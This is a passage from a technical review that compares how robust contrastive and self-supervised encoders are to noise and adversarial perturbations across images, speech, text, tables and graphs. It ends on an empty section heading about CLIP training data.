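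The studies also disagree about whether uniformity makes encoders more robust or more fragile. Both could be right, since spreading out a class's representations could help under heavy distortion but make the encoder more vulnerable to small, targeted changes. Testing encoders that differ only in uniformity against both kinds of perturbation would show whether this trade-off is real.

### A comparison across four tasks

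Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), reached a more favourable conclusion about self-supervised encoders. They compared seven of them with a supervised one, all ResNet-50s, using 34 tests on ImageNet. In 18 of these, each image gets its own perturbation. The other 16 add one universal perturbation to every image. The table gives the average relative drop in performance on each task, with the encoder frozen for the last three:

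| Encoder | ImageNet | Transfer to other datasets | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 46% | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| BYOL | 48% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| VICReg | 48% | 54% | 74% | 84% |
| Barlow Twins | 49% | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| SimCLR | 53% | 57% | 74% | 85% |
| DINO | 55% | 57% | 76% | 75% |
| Supervised | 55% | 60% | 78% | 79% |
| SwAV | 57% | 60% | 75% | 76% |

Most of the self-supervised encoders did better than the supervised one at classification, but SwAV did not. All eight encoders did badly at segmentation, which labels every pixel, and detection, which locates objects. The researchers suggest that the components added for these tasks matter more than the encoder.

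They present the ImageNet results as contradicting Gupta's, yet the two teams' measurements largely agree where they overlap. Under a single-step search with the smallest perturbation limit, both report 24.3% accuracy for SimCLR and 39.4% for BYOL, and they report 38.8% and 38.2% for the supervised network. The disagreement comes mainly from the choice of models and tests. MoCo v3 uses negative pairs, and its ResNet-50 version reached 42.7% in this test, ahead of the supervised network. Gupta's team tested only the vision transformer version of MoCo v3, which scored 46.7% against 61.4% for a supervised transformer. Negative pairs alone therefore don't determine how fragile an encoder is.

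Çağatan and colleagues also measured distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. This weakens the explanation based on spread-out classes, which relied on a comparison of two networks, but it doesn't undermine the benefit of removing false negatives.

The averages can mislead because they combine very different tests. Changing a single pixel leaves the supervised network with 73.3% accuracy, almost as high as on clean images. When an iterative search can change each colour value by one brightness level, every encoder's accuracy is 1.5% or less. An adversary would choose a strong attack, so a lead of several points in the table's averages offers little protection.

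Smaller studies also disagree. *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features* (Mehlman and Narayanan, 2025) found contrastive features more resistant than supervised ones, while *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that adding labels to contrastive training improved robustness.

### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning all the weights on a new dataset changed both the ranking and the size of the drops. Averaged over the encoders that Çağatan and colleagues tested, the drop under per-image perturbations was 60% with a linear probe and 49% after fine-tuning. Under universal perturbations, the drop was 49% with a linear probe and 43% after fine-tuning.

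With a linear probe, an encoder's ImageNet result predicted its drop well. The rank correlation was 0.79 for per-image perturbations and 0.83 for universal ones. After fine-tuning, it was only 0.12 for per-image perturbations but 0.88 for universal ones. Weaknesses that many images share seem to survive fine-tuning better than those specific to one image.

On CIFAR-10, under the single-step search, the supervised encoder with a linear probe lost 53% of its accuracy, less than any self-supervised encoder, and SwAV lost 79%. After fine-tuning, the supervised encoder lost 35%, more than any other, and SwAV lost 17%. This reversal didn't occur on CIFAR-100. The fine-tuning results are hard to check in detail because the supplement's tables for several datasets list identical per-image scores above different averages.

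### Making the perturbed copy a view

Since random augmentations rarely reach the worst direction, an obvious remedy is to search for it during training. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this with SimCLR in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. Their best version, the dual-stream method, works as follows:

1. The software makes two ordinary views of each image.
2. It searches for small perturbations of both views that make the contrastive loss as high as possible. This requires no labels.
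3. The optimiser lowers the sum of two contrastive losses, one for the ordinary pair and one for the perturbed pair.

With v and v′ for the two views, the perturbations and the training loss are

$$(\delta,\delta') = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty,\lVert\delta'\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell(v+\delta,\,v'+\delta'), \qquad L = \ell(v,v') + \ell(v+\delta,\,v'+\delta')$$

The norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The encoder uses the same weights for ordinary and perturbed images but separate normalisation settings, because the two kinds of image produce different statistics inside it.

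Jiang's team then fine-tuned the encoder on labelled images, again with perturbations. The table compares this with the same fine-tuning from random weights:

| Starting point | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, perturbed | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 79.90% | 49.36% | 49.12% | 23.07% |
| Adversarial contrastive pretraining | 82.19% | 52.82% | 56.77% | 28.33% |

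Most of the robustness on CIFAR-10 came from fine-tuning, since fine-tuning from random weights already gave 49% accuracy on perturbed images. Pretraining helped far more when labels were scarce. With labels for 1% of the images, an existing semi-supervised method reached 30.46% accuracy on perturbed images, and the pretrained version reached 50.67%.

By a rough count of passes through the network, each training step takes about seven times as much computation as in SimCLR, because each search took five steps. Pretraining ran for 1,000 epochs. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 39.8% at a limit of 8/255, but lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 86.2%. Removing likely false negatives improved these figures to 41.3% and 87.9%.

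Across 19 perturbations absent from training, the method from Jiang's team scored an average of 2.42 points higher than an earlier robust pretraining method, but it scored 0.23 points lower on Gaussian noise.

Higher scores in more recent work may not reflect greater robustness. *C-LEAD* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sur, 2025) reports 68.67% accuracy for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under an iterative search with a limit close to 8/255. But *C-LEAD* used the same kind of search in training and did not run AutoAttack. The search also seems to have been too weak, because an undefended ResNet-50 still scored 15.59% under it, while Gupta's undefended networks scored 0% under a similar one.

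### Robust fine-tuning of CLIP

Engineers can also add robustness to an existing encoder, which takes far less data than pretraining a new one. CLIP classifies an image without further training by choosing the class name whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways to make this classification more robust. Their own method, AdvFLYP, perturbs images from a million image-caption pairs to raise CLIP's contrastive loss, then trains the image encoder to match them with their captions again. Two added penalties limit how much the image vectors and the resulting matches change. Most earlier methods instead train on labelled ImageNet photographs, while FARE uses no labels and keeps each perturbed image's vector close to that of the clean image.

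The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets, with a limit of 1/255 for the perturbations:

| Version of CLIP | Clean | Iterative search | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.03% | 3.06% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 21.92% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.77% | 32.17% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 35.85% | 33.89% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 37.93% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% |

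TGA-ZSR shows why the choice of search matters. It came second under the iterative search, but AutoAttack found successful perturbations for almost every image.

AdvFLYP has the best robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 6.2 points on average. The drop is uneven across datasets, and on the satellite images of EuroSAT, clean accuracy fell from 38.32% to 24.43%. Robust accuracy also falls quickly as the perturbation limit increases. Under AutoAttack, it is 20.35% at a limit of 2/255 and 3.98% at 4/255.

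The contrastive loss explains only part of the improvement. When Xing's team applied it to ImageNet with class names as captions, it did no better than earlier methods. Generated captions for the same photographs helped, but less than the web data did. The variety of images and text also seems to matter.

Fine-tuning ran on a single A100 processor, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) calls this general approach cost-effective. However, *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), whose method improves on FARE's robustness by an average of 6.4%, describes adversarial fine-tuning of the whole image encoder as computationally intensive. It also tests a version that needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added parameters.

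## Does the claim hold for speech, text, tables and graphs?

Outside images, contrastive training has no consistent advantage on noisy inputs. In speech, the ranking of contrastive and non-contrastive encoders varies between studies, and on graphs, contrastive encoders are often less robust to noise than supervised ones. The best-known contrastive method for tables improves accuracy, but its developers never tested it on noisy input values. Most of the encoders that are most robust to noise were trained on similar noise, regardless of the loss function used.

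### Speech in background noise

A noisy speech input is a recording that also contains traffic, other voices, echo or hiss. Engineers express the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech.

The standard contrastive encoder for speech, wav2vec 2.0, is trained by hiding stretches of a recording. The network has to pick the sound that belongs in each gap from a set that includes sounds from elsewhere in the same recording. This training doesn't make noisy copies of recordings. HuBERT also fills gaps, but it predicts which cluster of similar sounds the hidden stretch belongs to, without negative pairs. WavLM modifies HuBERT. According to *InsideSSL* (2026), its training adds noise or a second voice to the input but keeps the clean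 recording's cluster labels as the target.

There is some reason to expect wav2vec 2.0 to ignore a steady hum. Robinson and colleagues proved that the best encoder drops any feature that an anchor shares with all its negatives, and a hum that lasts for the whole recording is such a feature. But this applies only to steady noise that was in the training recordings, not to sudden noises such as a slammed door.

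Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, tested speech recognisers in 114 scenarios. They measured how much each scenario raised the word error rate and divided this by an estimate of how badly the scenario degraded the sound. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Word error rate, clean speech | Score, background noise | Score, white noise | Score, all non-adversarial scenarios |
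|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 19.0 | 26.0 | 42.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 7.7% | 13.1 | 17.6 | 33.5 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 15.5 | 16.2 | 33.5 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 8.7 | 9.6 | 33.6 |
| Whisper large | 8.0% | 3.1 | 2.9 | 13.0 |

HuBERT XL beats the plain version of wav2vec 2.0, but it is a much larger network. The self-trained version of wav2vec 2.0, which learned partly from transcripts produced by another model, does as well as HuBERT overall. The choice between these two ways of training wav2vec 2.0 therefore matters about as much as the choice between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.

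Whisper learned from transcribed audio. Its base version is almost exactly as accurate as wav2vec 2.0 large on clean speech, yet it scores less than half as much under both kinds of noise. Shah and colleagues note that Whisper's developers used little augmentation, and they suspect that its training audio already covered many acoustic environments. Across all the models they tested, the amount of training data made little difference, so its variety may matter more.

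As with images, a speech model's tolerance of ordinary noise is a poor predictor of its tolerance of attacks. The models ranked differently under attacks tailored to each recording. These attacks raised the word error rate by 31.1 points for wav2vec 2.0 large, the smallest rise among the main English models, and by 53.6 points for Whisper large.

Two smaller studies disagree about wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) added simulated noise to audiobook recordings and found HuBERT more robust at transcribing them. *Joint Learning using Mixture-of-Expert-Based Representation for Speech Enhancement and Robust Emotion Recognition* (2025) found the opposite for recognising emotions. Its authors trained identical classifiers on clean speech, changed only the encoder, and tested on noisy speech. The table gives the F1 score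 averaged over the emotions, where 1 is perfect:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 0.422 | 0.502 | 0.555 |
| 5 dB | 0.303 | 0.406 | 0.506 |
| 0 dB | 0.191 | 0.311 | 0.410 |
| −5 dB | 0.136 | 0.233 | 0.287 |

Between 10 dB and −5 dB, HuBERT lost 68% of its score, wav2vec 2.0 lost 54% and WavLM lost 48%. The gap between WavLM and HuBERT is the most informative because they share an objective and differ mainly in whether noise was added during training. The comparison is imperfect because some versions of WavLM also learned from more, and more varied, audio than HuBERT.

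WavLM's advantage extends to real noise. *Self-Supervised Models for Phoneme Recognition* (2025) compared it with a supervised network on recordings of children reading in classrooms. On whole sentences, WavLM's error rate was higher than the supervised network's when there was little noise (12.5% against 10.6%), the same at medium levels (17.1%), and lower in heavy noise (26.8% against 30.0%).

Noise during pretraining may not be essential, though. *Noise-Robust Keyword Spotting through Self-supervised Pretraining* (2024) used Data2Vec, in which a network predicts the representations that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the full input. At moderate noise levels, this pretraining helped even when neither pretraining nor fine-tuning included noisy speech. A version pretrained to denoise did best. Its accuracy was about 16% higher, in relative terms, than that of supervised networks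 trained on noisy speech, and it kept an advantage under types of noise absent from training. These results are good evidence for self-supervised pretraining, but they don't test contrastive training, because Data2Vec has no negative pairs.

Engineers have also put noise into the contrastive task. The variant wav2vec-Switch, for example, learns from pairs of original and noisy versions of the same recording. *HuBERT-VIC* (2025) instead adds the variance, invariance and covariance terms of VICReg to HuBERT. To show that the added loss helps in such methods, researchers need a baseline trained on the same noisy recordings without it.

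### Missing and replaced words

A noisy sentence may contain typos, gaps or poorly chosen synonyms. Stability is harder to define for text than for images, because changing one word can change the meaning. "Hot" and "spicy" are interchangeable in a sentence about curry but not in one about the weather, so an encoder should not give the two versions of the weather sentence the same vector.

Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, tried to stabilise the sentence vectors of BERT, a widely used language model, without changing BERT itself. Their method works as follows:

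1. The software picks 70% of a sentence's content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and deletes them, masks them or replaces them with random synonyms from a dictionary.
2. BERT, with its weights frozen, turns the original and the altered sentence into vectors of 768 numbers.
3. A small trainable encoder compresses each vector to 128 numbers.
4. A contrastive loss treats the two compressed vectors as a positive pair.
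5. A decoder tries to restore BERT's vector for the original sentence from either compressed vector, and a second loss penalises its errors.

The researchers tested this on 3,000 new sentences by measuring the cosine similarity between each sentence and its altered copy. They also used each altered copy as a search query and counted how often the original came first among all 3,000. The table gives approximate results with 90% of content words altered:

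| Encoder | Similarity, masked | Similarity, deleted | Found, masked | Found, deleted | Found, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAE | 0.78 | 0.73 | 66% | 47% | 90% |
| SimCSE | 0.71 | 0.67 | 16% | 13% | 84% |
| BERT | 0.52 | 0.53 | below 16% | below 13% | 46% |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.39 | 0.26 | below 16% | below 13% | 67% |

The search test is more useful than the similarity test. CDAE is only slightly more stable than SimCSE on the similarity test, but it finds a masked sentence four times as often. The search test also shows that CDAE hasn't just given all sentences nearly the same representation.

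CDAE's lead is largest in the least realistic test, where 90% of content words are deleted. This reduces "A man plays a guitar on a crowded stage" to little more than "A a on a", so finding the original depends on grammatical words that carry almost none of its meaning. With 10% of content words altered, the four encoders had similar cosine similarities, and SimCSE was slightly ahead of CDAE under masking.

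The test also used the same three kinds of alteration that CDAE had trained on. None of the other encoders had trained on them, so the comparison mostly shows that training on an alteration makes an encoder more stable under it. It can't show that the contrastive loss was responsible, because Heydari and colleagues didn't train a version without that loss. SimCSE is also a contrastive method, so the fact that CDAE did better than SimCSE isn't evidence for contrastive training either. SimCSE did do better than plain BERT in these tests without having trained on altered words, but the version tested had also learned from labelled pairs of sentences.

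Heydari and colleagues leave open whether the more stable vectors are better for any practical task. They also didn't test typos, which may be a different problem for BERT because it splits unfamiliar words into fragments. A misspelt "guitar" can reach the network as several unrelated pieces. Training with deleted words and synonyms gives little reason to expect good results on misspelt search queries.

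### Contrastive training on tables

In a table, such as a hospital's patient records, each row is one input and each column one feature. Noise can mean wrong values, missing values or whole columns irrelevant to the task. Making views is difficult because tables have no equivalent of cropping or blurring an image. Adding 5 to every value might be harmless for blood pressure but would make no sense for number of children.

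SCARF, which Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *SCARF*, avoids this problem by borrowing values from other rows:

1. For each row in a batch, the software picks 60% of the columns at random.
2. It replaces each chosen value with the value of the same column in a randomly drawn training row, with a separate draw for every column.
3. The encoder and a projection head turn the original row and the altered row into vectors.
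4. InfoNCE trains the network to match each original row with its own altered copy among the altered copies of all rows in the batch.
5. Engineers discard the projection head, attach a classifier, and train the encoder and classifier together on labelled rows.

Every borrowed value is plausible for its column, but the combination may not be. For example, a six-year-old patient could receive an adult's weight. Altering only one of the two views worked better than altering both. If both lost 60% of their values independently, only 16% of the columns would still hold the original value in both, leaving little to match.

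This procedure should favour information that several columns share. In a wide table, a fact recorded in one column survives the alteration 40% of the time, while a fact recorded in three columns survives in at least one of them 78% of the time. A column unrelated to all the others is therefore a relatively poor clue for matching, much like independent noise in Ji and colleagues' theory. SCARF could lose such a column whether it is irrelevant or useful.

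Bahri and colleagues tested SCARF on 69 public datasets and compared it with autoencoders. One of these used SCARF's own way of altering rows, which separates the effect of the loss from that of the alterations. The table gives the average relative gain in accuracy over a network without pretraining:

| Pretraining | All labels | 25% of labels | 30% of labels randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCARF | 2.35% | 3.69% | 2.26% |
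| Autoencoder, SCARF's alterations | 2.24% | 1.70% | 1.99% |
| Autoencoder, Gaussian noise | 1.56% | 1.66% | 1.61% |
| Autoencoder, unaltered rows | 1.11% | 0.78% | 0.91% |

When all labels were available, the contrastive loss added almost nothing to what the alterations achieved with a reconstruction loss. It made a clear difference only when labels were scarce. The averages overstate the typical gain because they leave out datasets on which pretraining had no clear effect. Each average may also cover a different set of datasets. Using the alterations as ordinary augmentation in supervised training, without pretraining, worked far worse.

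None of these experiments made the input values noisier. They show that SCARF helps with scarce or wrong labels, which is a different claim.

### Columns that carry no information

One of the 69 datasets comes close to a test of noisy inputs. *Attention versus Contrastive Learning of Tabular Data* (Rabbani, Medri and Samad, 2024) lists it as Madelon, an artificial two-class dataset with 500 columns. It was made for a feature-selection contest, and most of its columns are deliberately useless. In Bahri and colleagues' results, a network without pretraining reached 54.2% on it, barely better than guessing, and SCARF raised this to 70.2%. But the autoencoder with the same alterations reached 68.8%, and the one with Gaussian noise reached 68.2%. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 71.6% with default settings and no pretraining. Pretraining evidently helped the network cope with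 useless columns, but most of the benefit didn't depend on a contrastive loss.

SCARF pretraining gave no benefit on Bioresponse, an even wider dataset with 1,776 columns. The network scored 75.5% with or without it, and XGBoost scored 78.3%. SCARF beat XGBoost on about 40 of the 69 datasets.

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) explains why useless columns hurt ordinary neural networks. When the researchers added columns of random numbers to real tables, simple networks fell further behind tree models, and when they removed uninformative columns, the gap narrowed. A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time, so it can leave a useless column out. A simple network starts by mixing all the columns, and it trains just as well on arbitrary mixtures of the columns as on the originals, so it has to learn from the data which combinations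 of its inputs correspond to meaningful columns. When the researchers mixed the columns this way, the networks overtook the trees.

SCARF uses a simple network of this type, but it alters columns individually, so pretraining could teach the network where the columns are. Results on Madelon only weakly support this idea, because Gaussian noise, which does not target any particular column, helped almost as much.

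Later comparisons of SCARF with other methods are mixed. Rabbani and colleagues tested 13 methods, including SCARF with five ways of altering rows, on 28 datasets. They found that contrastive learning was clearly ahead on high-dimensional data, that traditional methods were often better on easy datasets, and that no method was best everywhere. Wide tables often contain useless columns, but the study didn't vary how many there were.

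Mazrouei (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?*, held the encoder fixed and changed the pretraining objective. The experiment covered 14 classification tasks with labels for 10% of the rows. The scores are AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one:

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Random forest (decision trees) | 0.9015 |
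| VIME (restores replaced values and detects which they were) | 0.8978 |
| Mazrouei's method (restores hidden values) | 0.8954 |
| SCARF | 0.8943 |
| SubTab (learns from subsets of the columns) | 0.8913 |
| No pretraining | 0.8899 |

Mazrouei's method did not differ significantly from any of the other three pretraining methods. This doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, because the comparison covered only 14 tasks and used simplified versions of the published methods. But a large advantage for SCARF's loss should have been visible.

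Mazrouei also tested noisy inputs, though only with his own method. When he hid 30% of the values in the test rows, the pretrained network scored 0.0245 higher than the one without pretraining, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Only the pretrained network had trained with hidden values, at the same 30% rate. With 5% of labels, pretraining helped on one of the four tables that already had many missing numbers, compared with seven of the other ten. Four tables are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that training with artificially hidden values may not help with naturally missing ones, which are often not missing at random.

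His loss also includes a term that matches two altered views of each row, without using negatives. Removing this term had no detectable effect on results for the four tables with missing values. This is weak evidence that the term is unimportant, because with only four tables the main significance test could not have reached significance, however large the effect.

The strongest results on useless columns come from TabPFN, which isn't contrastive. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model trained on millions of artificial tables. It classifies the rows of a new table in a single pass, using the labelled rows as examples. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) gave it artificial tables with two informative columns and added random columns to raise the total from 4 to 512. Its AUC stayed high and stable. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026)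 compared it with XGBoost on 49 datasets. Padding the tables with noise lowered TabPFN's average score from 0.854 to 0.845 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.821, so TabPFN kept its lead but was no more stable. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, TabPFN's developers likewise found it no more vulnerable than other methods to uninformative columns and outliers.

TabPFN was trained on artificial tables designed to include uninformative columns, missing values and outliers. Hu and Ghelichi suggest that this may be why it ignores useless columns, but they note that confirming this would require retraining the model on different tables. None of these studies tests SCARF in the same way. The nearest equivalent is Van Assel and colleagues' experiment, which used linear encoders on single-cell data with artificial noise.

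### Changed edges in graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph encoder computes each node's vector by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours, so a false edge adds information from a node that should not be a neighbour. Noise can affect the edges or the features. GraphCL, a graph version of SimCLR, makes views by randomly removing nodes, changing edges or hiding features.

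Guerranti, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*, tested whether such encoders withstand changed edges. They trained each contrastive encoder without labels and added a linear probe. They then let several attacks add or remove up to 5% of the edges, and kept the result of the most damaging one. The table gives the relative accuracy drop when the task is to classify whole graphs in three standard datasets. GCN and GIN are supervised networks:

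| Method | PROTEINS | NCI1 | DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 8.0% | 54.6% | 87.6% |
| GIN | 30.2% | 49.2% | 74.5% |
| GraphCL | 38.9% | 55.9% | 75.3% |
| InfoGraph | 50.8% | 78.1% | 68.9% |
| AD-GCL | 64.3% | 80.0% | 61.7% |

On PROTEINS and NCI1, all three contrastive methods had larger drops than both supervised networks. Clean accuracy can't explain the largest difference, because GCN and AD-GCL had clean accuracies within half a point of each other on PROTEINS but ended at 68.0% and 26.3%. On DD, the order was almost reversed.

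AD-GCL's result is surprising because its training already searches for harmful changes, by learning which edges to remove from a view to make two views as hard as possible to match. But making views hard to match doesn't necessarily make a classifier fail, and the attacks could add edges as well as remove them.

Architecture accounts for some of the differences. GCN and GIN were both trained with labels, but on PROTEINS GCN dropped by 8.0% and GIN by 30.2%. GIN is the fairer baseline because contrastive methods for whole graphs usually build on it. Averaged over the three datasets, GIN dropped by 51% and GraphCL by 57%, so the disadvantage of ordinary contrastive training may be modest.

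When the task was to classify the nodes within one large graph, one contrastive method did far better than the rest. Three of the datasets are small citation networks and the fourth, OGB-arXiv, is a much larger one:

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (supervised) | 23.5% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 82.7% |
| GraphCL | 24.0% | 21.9% | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| GCA | 22.1% | 27.5% | 27.8% | out of memory |
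| DGI | 9.1% | 7.5% | 5.2% | 11.5% |

GraphCL and GCA were about as fragile as the supervised network, while DGI lost much less accuracy and was also the most accurate on clean graphs. DGI trains its encoder to tell whether a node's vector belongs with a summary of the real graph or comes from a corrupted copy, rather than to match two altered views. Guerranti and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain DGI's robustness, but they didn't test it. Familiarity with the noise is an unlikely explanation, because DGI's corrupted copies change the node features but keep the original edges. Another possible explanation is that DGI's encoder has a single layer, so a false edge affects only the nodes it connects, whereas in a deeper network the error spreads to their neighbours.

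In these experiments, an attacker chose which edges to change. Random changes did less damage, and Guerranti's team warns that earlier studies overestimated robustness by relying on them. A stronger attack could lower the accuracies further, so the reported figures are only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) aims for a lower bound by guaranteeing that no change within a set limit can alter the prediction. Guerranti's team also left the node features unchanged, so their results give little evidence about citation networks in which the text of the papers is noisy.

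### Did the test noise resemble the training noise?

The answer varies widely between fields:

| Model | Alterations or noise in training | Noise in the test | Similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | Hidden stretches, no added noise | Background noise, white noise, echo | No |
| WavLM | Added noise and second voices | Background and classroom noise | Yes |
| CDAE | Deleted, masked and replaced words | The same three | Identical |
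| SCARF | Values from other rows | Wrong or missing labels only | No noisy inputs |
| Mazrouei's method | 30% of values hidden | 30% of values missing | Yes |
| TabPFN | Artificial tables with useless columns | Useless columns | Yes |
| GraphCL | Random changes to the graph | Edges chosen by an attack | Partly |
| DGI | Altered node features | Edges chosen by an attack | No |

Most of the good results come from tests that resembled the training. The main exceptions are Data2Vec, which uses no negative pairs, and DGI, whose advantage may come from its architecture.

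No study in the four fields separates the effect of a contrastive loss on robustness to noisy inputs from the effects of data and augmentation. The speech benchmark tests realistic noise, but its models differ in size, training data and objective. CDAE's developers changed the loss, the training sentences and the added network together. In the graph experiments, the supervised and contrastive methods differ in architecture and augmentation as well as loss. Only the table experiments isolate the loss, by giving an autoencoder the same altered rows as SCARF or by keeping the encoder fixed, but they left the input values clean. Repeating Bahri and colleagues' comparison with useless columns and wrong values added to the test tables would fill this gap with little extra work.

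## Is CLIP robust, or did its training data already contain the test conditions?

CLIP handles drawings, odd camera angles and other unusual images far better than classifiers trained on ImageNet do. Much of its advantage on drawings and paintings depends on other drawings and paintings in its training data. It is still unclear whether CLIP is robust to blur and grain or had already seen them in training, because the experiments that removed drawings from the data left blurry and grainy photographs in it.

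### Accuracy beyond what ImageNet predicts

A model that does well on ImageNet usually does well on related tests too, so high accuracy on sketches may only mean that the model is good in general. Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers take a group of models trained on ImageNet and fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on the unusual test from accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a new model f is its accuracy beyond that prediction:

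$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

One such test is ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet's test images. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it, while the original CLIP models lose 6. An ImageNet model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet would then score about 63% on ImageNetV2, and a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 69%. The 6-point difference is the CLIP model's effective robustness.

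CLIP's result drew attention because years of research on more reliable training had not raised robustness on this kind of test. CLIP also beat the prediction on sketches, on paintings and other renditions, and on everyday objects photographed from unusual viewpoints. These are all natural shifts, meaning nobody degraded the test images with software, so high effective robustness on them is not direct evidence of how CLIP handles blurred or grainy inputs.

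### The data or the loss

Fang's team tested five differences between CLIP and earlier models as possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random subset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

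To test whether the captions explain CLIP's robustness, the team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on these photographs with the captions and CLIP's contrastive loss, and another with class labels and a standard classification loss. Both networks followed roughly the same curve, and neither came close to the original CLIP models. The experiment is small, and the caption network reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, but the comparison uses the same images while changing both the captions and the loss.

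Changing the images had a much larger effect. Fang's team pretrained an encoder with SimCLR on 15 million other Flickr photographs from the YFCC collection. They fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of these photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the unusual tests, while CLIP, trained on the same photographs with full captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both had higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet, so language was not essential to that robustness. But SimCLR is also contrastive, so this experiment can't show that a contrastive loss was unnecessary.

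Encoders pretrained on ImageNet alone provide a more direct test of the loss. SimCLR-v2, SimSiam and SwAV all had little or no effective robustness. This is strong evidence that matching views does not by itself produce CLIP's kind of robustness. Fang and colleagues tested only natural shifts, so their results don't settle the dispute over ImageNet-C.

Rewording the prompts sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Random guesses are equally bad on both tests, so adding them shrinks the gap between the two scores. Effective robustness can therefore mislead when one model is much less accurate than another.

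Fang's team concluded that the training images are the main cause of CLIP's robustness, but their experiments don't identify which property of the images matters. Varied images might teach an encoder features that work on almost anything. Or the model might do well on sketches simply because its training images from the web included sketches. Training data are called contaminated if they contain the test images themselves, or other images in the same style or with the same distortion.

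### Removing the closest matches

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so researchers use LAION-400M instead, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. CLIP models trained on it are about as accurate on ImageNet as the original. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that LAION-400M contains near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, while ImageNet's training set contains near-copies of only 0.04%.

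CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that had duplicates in LAION, recognising up to 69% of them but only 35% of those without a close match. This correlation doesn't prove that the matches helped, since unusual sketches may be both rarer on the web and harder to recognise.

To find out, the researchers removed the matches and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity s of two images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. A training image x had to go if, for any test image t, it was closer to t than every ImageNet training image was:

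$$s(t,x) > \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,x')$$

Suppose the ImageNet photograph closest to a test sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6. The researchers would then remove every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. What remains of LAION is no closer to the test than ImageNet is. They began with about 200 million LAION images, after removing duplicates within the collection, and added ImageNet's own training images:

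| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | none | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| Pruned against six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

An ImageNet-trained model with 68.34% accuracy would typically reach about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Pruning therefore reduced CLIP's effective robustness there from about 36 points to about 31. The close matches account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

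### Removing the drawings altogether

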